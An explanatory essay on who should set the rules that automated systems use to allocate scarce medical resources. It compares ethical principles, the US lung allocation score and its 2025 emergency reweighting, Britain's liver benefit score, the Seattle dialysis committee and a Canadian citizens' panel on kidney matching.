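# Deliberative mini-publics and the rules AI systems follow when someone must be harmed

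## What are tragic tradeoffs and deliberative mini-publics?

When a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who will die without it, whoever chooses between them faces a tragic tradeoff, a choice in which every option sacrifices something of grave moral importance. Some hospitals and transplant agencies have written rules for such choices, and software applies some of those rules. A deliberative mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot or to mirror the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgment. Could such a group legitimately set the rules that automated systems follow when they decide who receives a scarce organ or treatment? Here, a group has legitimacy if it has the right to make a rule that others have reason to accept even when they disagree with it. Surveys can measure whether people do accept the rule, but that is a separate question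 from legitimacy.

Suppose the two patients are Ruth and Owen. Ruth is 70 and was healthy until she caught pneumonia. She reached the hospital at noon and will die within hours without the ventilator. With it, she has a 50% chance of recovering and could then expect to live about 12 more years. Owen is 40. He arrived at two o'clock with a milder pneumonia that would kill him in a day or two without the ventilator. With it, he has an 80% chance of recovering, but he also has a progressive illness and could then expect to live only about six more years.

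### How much to provide, and who gets it

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt examined such choices in *Tragic Choices* (1978), and Bobbitt returned to the book's argument in *Time* magazine during the COVID-19 pandemic. In their terms, a society makes a first-order choice when it decides how much of a good there will be, such as how many ventilators its hospitals own, and a second-order choice when it decides who gets the good. Ruth and Owen's case involves a second-order choice about who gets the machine, but earlier decisions about supply made that choice necessary.

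More money would not always have prevented these tradeoffs. Han and Koch (2020) recount in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that New York State's planners considered stockpiling ventilators for a pandemic but rejected the idea because hospitals would still have had too few trained staff to run the machines.

Bobbitt calls such choices tragic because every way of making them compromises at least one of a society's deepest values. He also distinguishes them from the trolley problem, in which a driver must suddenly swerve towards one victim or another. Shortages are predictable, and societies rather than individuals are accountable for them. Because shortages are predictable, somebody can write a rule before Ruth and Owen fall ill.

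The psychologist Philip Tetlock drew a different distinction, between tragic and taboo tradeoffs. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods. A taboo tradeoff is between a sacred value and a secular one, typically a life and money, while a tragic tradeoff is between two sacred values.

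In one of their experiments, 228 people read a story about a hospital administrator. Some read that he had one liver for two dying boys, and others read that he could either pay for one boy's transplant or spend the $1,000,000 on equipment and salaries. The researchers also varied whether he decided quickly or after long thought. When he had to choose between the boys, readers' outrage averaged 3.18 on a seven-point scale if he thought for a long time and 4.37 if he found the decision easy. When he had to choose between a boy and the money, long thought raised outrage from 3.23 to 4.48, and readers judged him more harshly for hesitating even if he saved the boy.

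Deciding how many ventilators to buy sets lives against money and so invites the taboo reaction, but deciding between Ruth and Owen does not. This is mildly encouraging for mini-publics, which spend days deliberating on a question, although reactions to a short story about one administrator are weak evidence of how a country would react to a panel's rule.

### Principles for choosing between patients

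A doctor can estimate that Owen is more likely to survive, but no measurement can establish that the patient with the better chance should get priority. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) state in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that medicine has no value-free criteria for allocation. They assess eight principles, and the ones that recur in rules for ventilators and organs lead to different choices between Ruth and Owen.

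The principle of saving the most lives favours Owen, because eight in ten patients like him would survive on the ventilator, compared with five in ten like Ruth. The principle is attractive because nobody has to compare the worth of one life with another's. Time on the ventilator also matters, since a patient who recovers quickly frees it for the next. The ventilator scheme in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* therefore starts with patients who have both a high chance of survival and a short expected stay.

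Counting life-years, the years of life a treatment is expected to add, reverses the result. Ruth's expected gain is 0.5 × 12, or 6 years, and Owen's is 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 years. Persad and his co-authors accept that more years are better than fewer, but object that the total doesn't reflect who receives them. Ruth, for example, has already lived 30 years longer than Owen.

That objection is the starting point of the fair innings view, which gives priority to people who have not yet had a normal span of life. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the feeling behind it, that a person who dies before the normal span has been cheated, while one who outlives it is "living on borrowed time". The length of a fair innings is open to dispute. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, credits the argument to the philosopher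 John Harris and says a fair innings was about 70 years when Harris first wrote and is perhaps 80 now. Ruth has had her fair innings if the threshold is 70, but if it is 80, both patients fall short, Owen by four times as much as Ruth. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* defends a nearly identical verdict, favouring 5 more years for a 40-year-old over 6 for a 70-year-old because of the age at which each would otherwise die.

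"Worst-off first" favors Ruth if it refers to a person's present condition, because she is sicker and will die sooner, but it favors Owen if it refers to a whole life, because he has lived fewer years. Persad and his co-authors reject sickest-first outright because it disregards how well the patient will do after treatment and relies on the tacit assumption that the shortage will pass in time to save everyone else. They accept priority for the young only in combination with other principles, because alone it would put a two-month-old baby ahead of a 20-year-old woman.

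First come, first served gives the machine to Ruth, who arrived two hours earlier. Its defenders call it a natural lottery, and it spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. Persad and colleagues argue that in practice it favours people who hear sooner and travel faster, who tend to be better off. A real lottery has no such bias and is hard to corrupt, but it ignores how much each patient stands to gain. Someone who could gain 40 years would have the same chance as someone who could gain four months. Health systems have seldom used lotteries. *Lottery or Triage?* cites Oregon's draw for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme, as a rare case. It also reports that a widely cited 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommended lotteries for COVID-19 patients with similar prognoses. Ruth's and Owen's prognoses, with a gap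 of 50% to 80%, are probably too different for that recommendation to apply.

Persad and his co-authors conclude that no single principle is enough and that a defensible system must combine several. Their own system gives priority to younger people who have not yet lived a complete life, and also uses prognosis, the number of lives saved and a lottery. Reasonable people can accept all of these principles and still disagree about how much weight each should get.

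They may not accept the list, either. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, surveyed 1,267 people, most of them recruited in Switzerland. For donor organs, 84% of lay respondents rated sickest-first as fair and 70% rated the waiting list as fair. Persad and his co-authors reject both principles. Lay respondents thought a lottery very unfair. They answered an online questionnaire without evidence or discussion, so their answers may not be their considered views. Still, the results show that ethicists and the public could write rules that differ on fundamentals.

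### How a mini-public works

*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) draws on databases that document well over a thousand mini-publics, with a sharp rise since 2010. In a well-known case, an Irish citizens' assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed it by referendum in 2018.

Organisers begin with sortition, a lottery that they usually adjust so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and similar traits. They first post invitations to a large random sample of residents, typically 10,000 to 20,000 in Canada and Australia, according to Česnulaitytė in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They then draw the panel from the people who accept. A plain draw would produce a panel that was too old and too highly educated, because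 older and more educated people accept more often.

The organisers therefore draw the final panel under quotas. They fix its size, and for each group (women, say, or people without a degree) they set a minimum and a maximum number of seats. Any set of volunteers that has the right size and meets every quota is a feasible panel, and a computer picks one feasible panel at random. Volunteers' chances cannot all be equal, because if few people without a degree volunteer, each of them is more likely to get a seat than a graduate is.

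Flanigan and others designed an algorithm that makes volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas permit. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out that the resulting lottery chooses among only a few panels, so some volunteers' chances become tightly linked. The paper proposes spreading the draw as widely as possible over the panels that meet the quotas.

Some groups can also be less likely to be invited in the first place. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) notes that the postal lists some organisers use under-represent rural areas and Hispanic households, among others. Quotas can correct for this only if organisers set them for the affected groups.

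The panel first hears from and questions experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue. In longer processes, members can ask for more witnesses. An independent advisory group often assembles the evidence and tries to keep it balanced. Members then weigh the options in small groups, where trained facilitators make sure everyone gets to speak. Finally, they vote on joint recommendations, sometimes attaching a minority report, or answer a closing questionnaire.

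Outsiders often cannot check how balanced the evidence was. *CJCheck Stage 1* (Thomas, Sims and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 38 published citizens' juries on health and found that only two had made the experts' presentations available.

The three main forms differ in size, length and output. The averages below come from Česnulaitytė's chapter, which covers only processes that a public authority commissioned.

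| | Citizens' jury | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual size | 12 to 25 people | 40 to 150 people | Some hundreds |
| Average size in the OECD data | 34 | 90 | 226 |
| Average meeting time | 4.1 days | 18.8 days | 1.6 days |
| Output | Joint answer to a set question | Detailed joint recommendations | Members' individual opinions before and after discussion |

The OECD average for juries is high because Česnulaitytė groups them with similar Canadian and Australian panels, which usually seat 36 to 45. The figures for assemblies come from only six cases. Names are an unreliable guide. She reclassified five self-described citizens' assemblies as juries, and DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* uses "citizens' assembly" as the general term for nearly all such bodies. Size and output are better guides. A jury or an assembly has to agree on a text, or at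 least outvote its dissenters, whereas a deliberative poll keeps each member's answers separate and leaves someone else to interpret the overall result.

### Rules fixed in advance

A decision rule is an instruction, fixed in advance, for how a system should rank people or choose between harms. Examples include the weighted scores that rank candidates for a donated organ and New York's ventilator protocol, which the state drafted in 2007 and revised in 2015.

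As Han and Koch describe the protocol, the attending doctor examines the patient and sends the data to a triage officer or committee that never meets the patient. The officer or committee first checks for a short list of conditions that cause almost immediate death even with aggressive treatment, then considers the patient's SOFA score, which measures organ failure and is higher when the failure is worse. A score below 7 puts a patient in the red category, which has the highest priority for a ventilator, and a score from 8 to 11 puts a patient in yellow. Staff repeat the assessment after 48 and 120 hours, and a patient who has not improved enough can lose the ventilator. If several adults have equal priority, a lottery decides who gets one.

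If Owen scores 6 and Ruth scores 10, Owen gets the ventilator. His progressive illness makes no difference, because the protocol counts only survival of the present emergency, and neither does Ruth's age. The officer may only assign each of them a colour, not compare them.

A doctor at the bedside might notice something about Ruth that the protocol's drafters never imagined, and act on it. But her decision covers only these two patients, and a colleague on the next ward may decide differently. Bobbitt worries about leaving such decisions to doctors because each doctor owes loyalty to her own patient, and thousands of loyal decisions can add up to gross inequality by wealth and race without anyone having to give a reason in public.

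People can object to a written rule because its criteria, and sometimes its reasons, are there to read. During the pandemic, two hospitals, one in New Jersey and one in Queens, withdrew their protocols after the documents became public. A rule also treats like cases alike, so applying it repeats bad decisions as well as good ones. Software makes this problem worse because a human triage officer may reject an absurd result, but a program will not unless someone has programmed it to.

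Small choices in drafting therefore have large effects. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* simulated five ventilator protocols on the records of 3,707 admissions to a New York hospital system. With one bed for every two patients, ranking people by age band saved roughly 16 more lives per thousand patients than New York's protocol did, and about 3,000 more life-years. No doctor would notice a difference of that size from treating individual patients. The results don't show that New York was wrong to leave age out, since its drafters had ethical grounds for doing so, but somebody had to make that decision, and it meant fewer lives would be saved.

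In New York, a state body called the Task Force on Life and the Law decided the content of the guidelines, with advice from a working group of clinicians and ethicists. Before deciding, it held 13 focus groups around the state in 2011, because it thought the guidelines had to reflect New Yorkers' values, and it invited comments online. If a mini-public set the rule instead, its members would decide whether Ruth's age should count.

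## How do automated systems already decide who gets an organ?

In the United States, a computer already ranks the candidates for donated lungs. It gives each matching candidate a composite allocation score, a weighted sum of factors such as urgency and expected survival, and the candidate with the highest score gets the first offer. If that candidate's transplant team declines, the offer goes to the next candidate on the list. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the weights and the country's other organ allocation rules, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA).

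Lung allocation moved to this system, called continuous distribution, in March 2023. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) describes the older method as sorting candidates into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor hospital. A patient just outside the circle could lose an organ to a much less urgent patient just inside it. Under a composite score, a more distant patient gets fewer points for distance, but enough urgency can make up the difference.

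### How the lung score works

The calculation starts with two statistical models. One predicts how long a candidate would live during the next year without a transplant, and the other predicts how long she would live during the five years after a transplant. Researchers can check both predictions against what later happens to patients.

A rating scale then converts each fact about the candidate into a number from 0 to 1. The scale for urgency is not a straight line. OPTN (2025), in the summary of its lung committee's meeting of 17 November, lists it as a nonlinear curve with base 25. A curve of that kind that runs from 0 to 1 has the form

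(25^x − 1) / 24,

where x is the share of the coming year that the patient will probably lose. A predicted loss of half the year earns a rating of (5 − 1)/24, or about 0.17, and a predicted loss of nine-tenths earns about 0.71. A straight line would give 0.5 and 0.9. The curve therefore keeps most of the priority for people very close to death. That is a moral choice, although it looks like a technical one.

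Finally, the computer multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights before and after a change that took effect in May 2026.

| Factor | What earns points | Old weight | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Short expected survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcome | Long expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
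| Candidate biology | A blood type, immune profile or height that rules out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | Being under 18, or having once donated an organ | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Several of the principles in the choice between Ruth and Owen also apply here. The points for waiting-list survival give priority to the sickest patients. The points for outcome count life-years, but only the first five, and the points for children give priority to the young. The biology points help people who would otherwise wait longer because fewer donors suit them. The points for placement efficiency are there to save travel, time and money. Unlike the others, they don't reflect a moral claim, since living near a donor doesn't give anyone a stronger claim to a lung.

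No survival data could show that urgency and outcome should count equally, or that being a child should earn up to 20 points.

### Two invented patients

Suppose candidates A and B are waiting for the same lungs. A is somewhat more urgent and much harder to match, but is far from the donor hospital, while B is close to it. Both are adults who have never donated an organ, so neither earns access points. Their ratings are invented and stay the same as the weights change.

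| Factor | A's rating | B's rating | A, old points | B, old points | A, new points | B, new points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 11.8 |
| Post-transplant outcome | 0.7 | 0.7 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Candidate biology | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Patient access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 0.2 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 14.3 |
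| **Total** | | | **42.0** | **41.0** | **40.8** | **44.0** |

The new weights move B ahead of A, although neither patient has changed. If the other weights shrink in proportion, the order flips once placement efficiency counts for more than about 11.2% of the score.

The weights also determine how much of one factor can offset another. Under the old weights, the largest possible advantage in distance could offset a gap of 0.40 in the urgency rating. Now it can offset a gap of 0.64. Few people would think of the change this way, but any panel asked to set such weights would need to see these trade-offs.

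OPTN changed both the weights and the distance scale, so the effect on real patients like A and B would also depend on how far each was from the donor.

### Who chooses the weights

OPTN's committees, made up largely of transplant specialists, propose weights, and its board adopts them. For a planned kidney score, OPTN also invited the wider transplant community to take part. Between 27 January and 23 March 2022, 431 people compared eight kinds of candidate online, in 28 pairs. For each pair, they marked which candidate should have priority and how strongly, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). A technique called the analytic hierarchy process turned their answers into weights.

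A patient who could no longer have dialysis came out on top. A patient a short drive from the donor hospital came last.

These were mostly the preferences of people who work in transplantation. Larkin reports that 65% of participants were transplant hospital professionals and another 11% had other transplant, medical or research jobs. Patients and relatives made up 10%, staff of organ procurement organisations 8% and laboratory professionals 6%. The general public and "other" together made up 1%, about four people. Larkin warned the kidney committee that this was not a public opinion survey and that the pooled results leaned towards the hospital professionals.

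A second set of results gave the six groups equal weight. That removed the lean towards hospitals, but about four members of the public and others then counted for as much as about 280 hospital professionals. Neither set of results represents a cross-section of Americans.

The participants left several questions unsettled. One ranked past living donors above everybody because a donor had given up a "safety net" for someone else. Another would have offered the donor the kidney and then asked whether he would wait for the next one. A third thought urgency was too easy for hospitals to game, and a fourth wanted to know whether the patient's own behaviour had contributed to the emergency. The exercise collected their judgments without requiring them to answer one another. The committee could also depart from the results because it had to consider its own priorities and federal law.

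The kidney score has not come into use. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency ordered OPTN to pause work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with a problem called allocation out of sequence. By January 2026, a working group had drafted a faster procedure for kidneys that are hard to place, and HRSA and the board were reviewing it. The wider reform was still on hold, so kidney patients remained under the older system of classes.

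### The emergency change to the lung score

The regional organisations that recover organs and offer them to hospitals sometimes skip candidates on the computer's list, often to place an organ faster. This is called allocation out of sequence. In October 2025 HRSA reported a rise in the practice that coincided with the new lung score, and OPTN's board asked the lung committee to propose a remedy.

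HRSA had a serious argument, because about 15% of lungs went to patients out of sequence in 2024. A ranking does not decide who gets a lung when staff bypass it, however carefully a committee chose its weights. An HRSA representative told the committee that allocation had to be orderly rather than arbitrary. Compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation most, and had held up better in the West. The representative added that OPTN now faced legal liability, and that legal costs were drawing money away from patients.

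Giving proximity more weight was supposed to help by shortening the offer process. Hospitals have an hour to answer the first notification and then 30 minutes for each candidate, so a committee member calculated that going through the first 20 candidates could take at least 11 hours. If the top candidates are closer together, fewer hospitals have to respond. In simulations, the version the board later chose cut the median number of transplant centres among the first 25 places from 16 to 14 and shortened travel by about 100 nautical miles. But by the committee member's arithmetic, 20 candidates at 30 minutes each would take just as long however close their hospitals were to one another.

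On 17 November all 12 committee members who voted chose to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring. The vice chair then asked which change they would pick if the board insisted on one. Nine chose a weight of 15% with a new distance scale, and three abstained. Critics of the board have since stressed the unanimous vote against a change, but the board adopted the fallback the committee had chosen.

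The board did so three days later, by 30 votes to 2, at an online meeting scheduled for two hours. According to OPTN (2025), it used an emergency power that let it act before asking for public comment. The five extra points came proportionally from all the other factors, so each fell to 85/90 of its old weight. The board had to submit the change for public comment within six months of its taking effect. The change expires after twelve months unless the board acts again.

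### The case against the change

The critics' best evidence comes from the board's own meeting, where HRSA's figures showed that out-of-sequence allocation was already falling sharply for all organs, especially lungs, towards its level before the new score. Some board members reasonably worried that the improvement wouldn't last once people stopped watching. A few more months of data, which the committee had asked for, could have tested this.

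The timing also weakens the claim of an emergency. The new weights did not take effect until May 2026, nearly six months after the vote. Neeraj Sinha, who submitted one of the most detailed public comments, took the delay as evidence that the situation had never met the threshold for an emergency. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups wrote to HRSA and OPTN to ask when the change would begin, whether the public would have a say and why the board had overridden its experts.

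The opponents' campaign goes further than the evidence when it warns that the new weights will raise mortality on the waiting list. The simulations showed a slight increase in deaths at 15%, small enough to be chance, and a clearer rise above that. But they don't show that the change is safe either. An analyst from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which evaluates the system's results, told the committee that deaths on the list are so rare that harm would take a long time to show. Longer waits may also leave some patients much sicker by the time they get a transplant, which a count of deaths would miss.

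The risk is greatest for short patients, who need smaller lungs and already receive fewer transplants. Most short adults are women, so a rule that disadvantages short patients mostly affects women. Having type O blood adds to the disadvantage. Sinha recounts that transplant rates for type O candidates fell unexpectedly after the score began in 2023, because the simulations had underestimated the effect of one change, and that OPTN raised their points that September to compensate. The emergency change then cut those points slightly, from 5 to 4.72, even though earlier simulations had been wrong about this group.

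Cutting every factor in proportion was a choice about which patients should lose priority, although it looks neutral and spared the board an argument over that question. Sinha wanted the board to reverse the change but proposed, if it would not, taking all five points from the 20 reserved for children. Other people would protect the children first. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, objected that the five points had come from medical urgency, but urgency lost about 1.4. Their better argument was that hospitals unwilling to travel for lungs can already filter out distant offers, so the score need not penalise patients whose hospitals are willing.

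Specialists had some reason to defend the score as it stood. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026) reviews early studies in which transplant rates rose after the score was introduced. Matthew Hartwig chaired the lung committee, so he was not a neutral judge of its work.

The public comment period closed on 3 July 2026. Shortly before the deadline, the Lung Transplant Foundation counted nearly 350 people who had commented through its website, most of them presumably using its template letter. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, the main professional society in the field, also strongly opposed the change, arguing that OPTN had produced too little evidence for either the new weights or the emergency procedure (ISHLT, 2026). Such comments show how well opponents organised but are weak evidence of what the wider public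 thinks.

The new weights stayed in force after the deadline. OPTN's (2026) agenda for the board's 16 July meeting listed no open-session vote on them. They will expire in May 2027 unless the board adopts or replaces them. The board may have trouble judging whether they worked. At a June meeting, one of its members was still asking for figures on out-of-sequence allocation broken down by organ, according to the OPTN (2026) summary.

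### Britain's liver score

The British formula for livers has caused a similar dispute, even though it has no table of weights to argue over. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, introduced the transplant benefit score in 2018. For each donated liver, a computer predicts how long each patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant, then subtracts the second number from the first. The patient with the largest difference generally gets the offer. The aim is to gain as many life-years as possible from each liver.

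In practice the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients, which most people would not expect from a rule that maximises life-years. This happened largely because the computer counts life-years only over the first five years.

Take two more invented patients. A 30-year-old would live for 3.6 of the next five years without a transplant, on average, and for 4.6 with one, so her score is 1.0. A 65-year-old would live for 2.2 years without a transplant and 4.2 with one, so his is 2.0. He gets the liver. She might have lived for another 40 years with it, but everything after the fifth year counts for nothing. Arvind Narayanan, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Solon Barocas made this criticism in a 2024 essay, *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

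The model's predictions have also been criticized. Attia and colleagues showed in *The Lancet* in 2023 that it could implausibly predict longer survival without a transplant for patients with liver cancer than for similar patients without cancer. This made the cancer patients' benefit from a new liver look too small.

The scheme can still be defended. Predictions over 20 or 30 years would be far less reliable than predictions over five, and a patient who will probably die this year has a strong claim at any age. Previously, livers went first to the transplant centre for the donor's area, so a patient's chances depended partly on where she was listed. NHS Blood and Transplant has reported fewer deaths on the waiting list since the change. However, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the score from other improvements in care, and total deaths could fall even if younger patients did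 worse.

Supporters of fair innings would find the shift towards older patients hard to accept, while people who put urgency first might welcome it. The shift came from a time limit inside a statistical model, where few members of the public would think to look for a decision about age. A panel that agreed to "maximise life-years" and left the details to statisticians could have adopted the same rule without knowing it.

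### How close these systems are to AI

The lung and liver scores are statistical formulas. Analysts fitted the survival models to the records of past patients, and anyone with the inputs could calculate a score on paper. The formulas do not change automatically with each new patient. An AI system that reads a patient's whole file and recommends a treatment would be far harder to inspect.

These formulas are still the closest working model for AI decision rules, because the moral part of the job is the same. A group of people decides in advance how much urgency, age or distance should count, and a machine then applies that decision to thousands of people the group will never meet. A formula can also be tested before anyone adopts it. The lung committee could see from simulations that short patients would probably be worse off at 15%, and a panel of citizens could look at the same results.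 Anyone can check that the lung score follows the chosen priorities by adding up five numbers, whereas the designers of a more complex AI system would first have to show that it follows them at all.

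## What have lay panels decided about transplants and other scarce treatment?

Specialists wrote the American and British scoring systems for allocating organs, but lay people have also decided who gets scarce treatment. The best-known case is a Seattle committee that began meeting in 1961 to choose which kidney patients would receive dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood.

### The Seattle dialysis committee

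Permanent kidney failure was always fatal until 1960. That year Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, invented a tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so staff could connect the patient to a dialysis machine repeatedly. According to Northwest Kidney Centers' *Our History*, the first outpatient centre opened in January 1962 with three beds, enough for nine patients.

Far more people than that needed treatment. The doctors did not want to choose among their own patients, so the county medical society appointed seven volunteers: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They kept their names secret and knew the patients only by number. Alexander (1962), a journalist, made the committee famous with an article in *Life* magazine.

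Doctors first screened out anyone who was medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. On their advice, the committee then excluded children and everyone over 45. It also admitted only residents of Washington State, whose taxes had paid for the research. By Alexander's account, these rules raised each remaining candidate's odds from one in 50 to about one in four, so they excluded far more people than the later case-by-case choices did. Ruth would have been too old, and Owen's progressive illness would probably have ruled him out before the committee saw his file.

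The committee had a list of factors to consider for the remaining patients, but no rule for how much weight to give each one. The list included sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential. At their first meeting, the members had discussed drawing straws instead, and the surgeon nearly voted for it.

Alexander used the members' memories to reconstruct one meeting, at which five patients were competing for two places. The members doubted that a housewife from Walla Walla could afford to move to Seattle. A chemist and an accountant had the best educations, but according to *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2009), the banker counted their comfortable finances against them because their families would not become a burden on society. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of character. The labour leader argued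 that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. Alexander concluded that the committee's reasoning favoured a man who had many children and no savings, and who fell ill when few other men were dying of the same disease.

Three decades later, the two surviving members gave interviews for the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*. By then, doctors and ethicists who had studied the committee's choices had found that middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of being chosen. John Darrah, the minister, said the members were never conscious of a bias, but that a committee with their makeup would of course tend in that direction.

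He also described the only time a patient came to a meeting. In 1963 an Asian-American man whom the committee had rejected as too old arrived with his lawyer and pleaded for his life. The members were so shaken that they bent the rule and accepted him. The same year, the committee rejected a 15-year-old girl, according to *The History of Home Hemodialysis* (Blagg, 1997). A family friend, an engineer who worked with Scribner, helped him build a machine that she could use at home. Both patients were treated despite the age limits, but only because one could appear in person and the other's family knew the engineer.

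David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier wrote the most influential attack on the committee in a 1967 law review article. Sanford quotes their complaint that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys", because members judged people by the standards of a middle-class suburb. Sanders and Dukeminier accepted that broad discretion might have been justified while dialysis was experimental. Once it was an established treatment, they thought any of the other methods they had considered was better than comparing candidates' social worth one by one.

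The committee stopped choosing patients because, by 1971, private insurance, state funds and donations could pay for every medically suitable patient whom doctors referred. According to the National Academies' *Kidney Failure and the Federal Government* (1991), other American centres had rationed dialysis on similar grounds until Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to kidney failure in 1972. In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, Congress made a new first-order choice that removed the need for the second-order one. Sanford puts the programme's cost at $229 million for about 16,000 patients in 1974 and $23.9 billion for 437,000 patients in 2007. Money cannot end the shortage of donor kidneys in the same way.

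### Deciding without giving reasons

The Seattle committee was a lay body, but it lacked most features of a deliberative mini-public. The medical society picked the members without a lottery and didn't try to match the population beyond including a range of occupations. Six of the seven were men. Two doctors briefed them and sat in on later meetings, but no facilitator ran the discussion, and no ethicist or patient gave evidence on what the criteria should be. The state official complained that the committee was making life-or-death decisions almost by intuition. The committee also chose patients itself, whereas most mini-publics recommend a policy and leave others to apply it.

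The committee also gave no reasons to the patients it turned down. In *Tragic Choices*, Calabresi and Bobbitt saw some advantages in bodies that do not have to account for their decisions, which they called "aresponsible", and they took the trial jury as their model. A jury represents the community, decides one case and disbands without explaining its verdict. If a jury refused Ruth the ventilator, no official would have to announce that a 70-year-old's life counted for less, and the society could ration ventilators while still maintaining that every life is priceless.

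They also recognised the drawbacks. If a jury gives no reasons, nobody can tell whether it treated similar cases the same way or simply disliked the patient. People who see enough verdicts will also start to infer a standard from them, roughly as happened in Seattle after Alexander's article appeared.

The argument has some force for a single hard case at the bedside. It is much weaker for an automated system, which needs a rule before the patient arrives, because a verdict without reasons settles Ruth's case but doesn't establish how to decide the next one.

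### A Canadian panel on kidney matching

The Canadian researchers who ran a public deliberation on kidneys in 2021 asked for general recommendations instead. They wanted to know whether Canada should give more weight to epitope matching, a finer kind of tissue match. Epitopes are the small segments of human leukocyte antigens that the immune system recognises, and these antigens are proteins that help the body tell its own cells from foreign ones. The better a donor's epitopes match the recipient's, the less likely the recipient is to reject the kidney.

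Rejection is the main reason transplanted kidneys fail. In Canada, more than 40% of kidneys from deceased donors stop working within ten years, and many of those patients need another. Better matching would help these patients and leave more kidneys for everyone else. However, Canada gives priority mainly to people who have waited longest, and the median wait is already nearly four years. If the best-matched patient came first, some people near the top of the list would wait longer. A patient whose epitopes are rare among donors might wait an exceptionally long time.

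Edwards, Bentley and colleagues (2023, *Adding epitope compatibility to deceased donor kidney allocation criteria*) recruited the panel by mailing invitations to 35,000 randomly selected households and advertising on Twitter and by word of mouth. Only 239 people expressed interest. The researchers chose among the eligible volunteers for a mix of regions, ages, education levels and other traits, and 32 took part. They excluded anyone who had kidney disease or was close to someone who did, so the people with the most to lose from the change were represented only by speakers and advisers.

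The panel was still unbalanced. Twenty-five of its 32 members had at least some university education. Twenty-three were white and none identified as Black, although kidney failure is more common among several minorities, including Black and Indigenous Canadians.

The panel met online for five two-hour sessions in November and December 2021. A kidney specialist, a bioethicist, an Indigenous elder and a patient each spoke for eight minutes and then took questions. In the second session, members discussed their hopes and concerns in small groups. Before the third, they received a scenario about two patients, one easy to match and one harder. It included the likely waits and how long the kidney would likely last under each system. Members spent two sessions writing and voting on recommendations, then discussed them with officials from four organ donation organisations.

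| Recommendation | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add epitope matching to the existing criteria | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Include safeguards or flexibility, for fairness | 28 | 0 | 3 |
| 3. Let people in seriously declining health receive less well-matched kidneys | 23 | 3 | 1 |
| 4. Consider quality of life as a priority | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| 5. Consider deteriorating health as a priority | 20 | 5 | 5 |
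| 6. Give matching high, but not absolute, priority | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| 7. Run a continuing public education programme | 27 | 1 | 2 |
| 8. Have a transition period and plan | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| 9. Assess results at least every five years and publish them | 29 | 0 | 0 |

The panel voted almost unanimously for recommendations that left the details open. Some members abstained on the second because it did not specify who needed a safeguard or what it should be. The panel split on more specific recommendations. Supporters of the fourth saw it as protection for people in remote areas, but most members thought quality of life was too subjective to measure. Opponents of the third and fifth worried about giving kidneys to people who would probably reject them. One member suggested letting quality of life decide about 10% of kidneys, a rule with a number that a computer could use, but the panel did not adopt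 it.

Members also considered a maximum waiting time and decided against recommending one. Time on the list mattered less to them than whether a patient's health was failing. In *Informing policymaking on epitope/eplet matching in kidney transplantation*, Edwards describes a member, called Evelyn, who thought nobody should have to wait 15 years but would still put a patient who was about to die ahead of one who had spent ten years on dialysis and could have a transplant later. This is a version of sickest-first, which Persad and his co-authors reject, but the panel combined it with a strong preference for kidneys that last.

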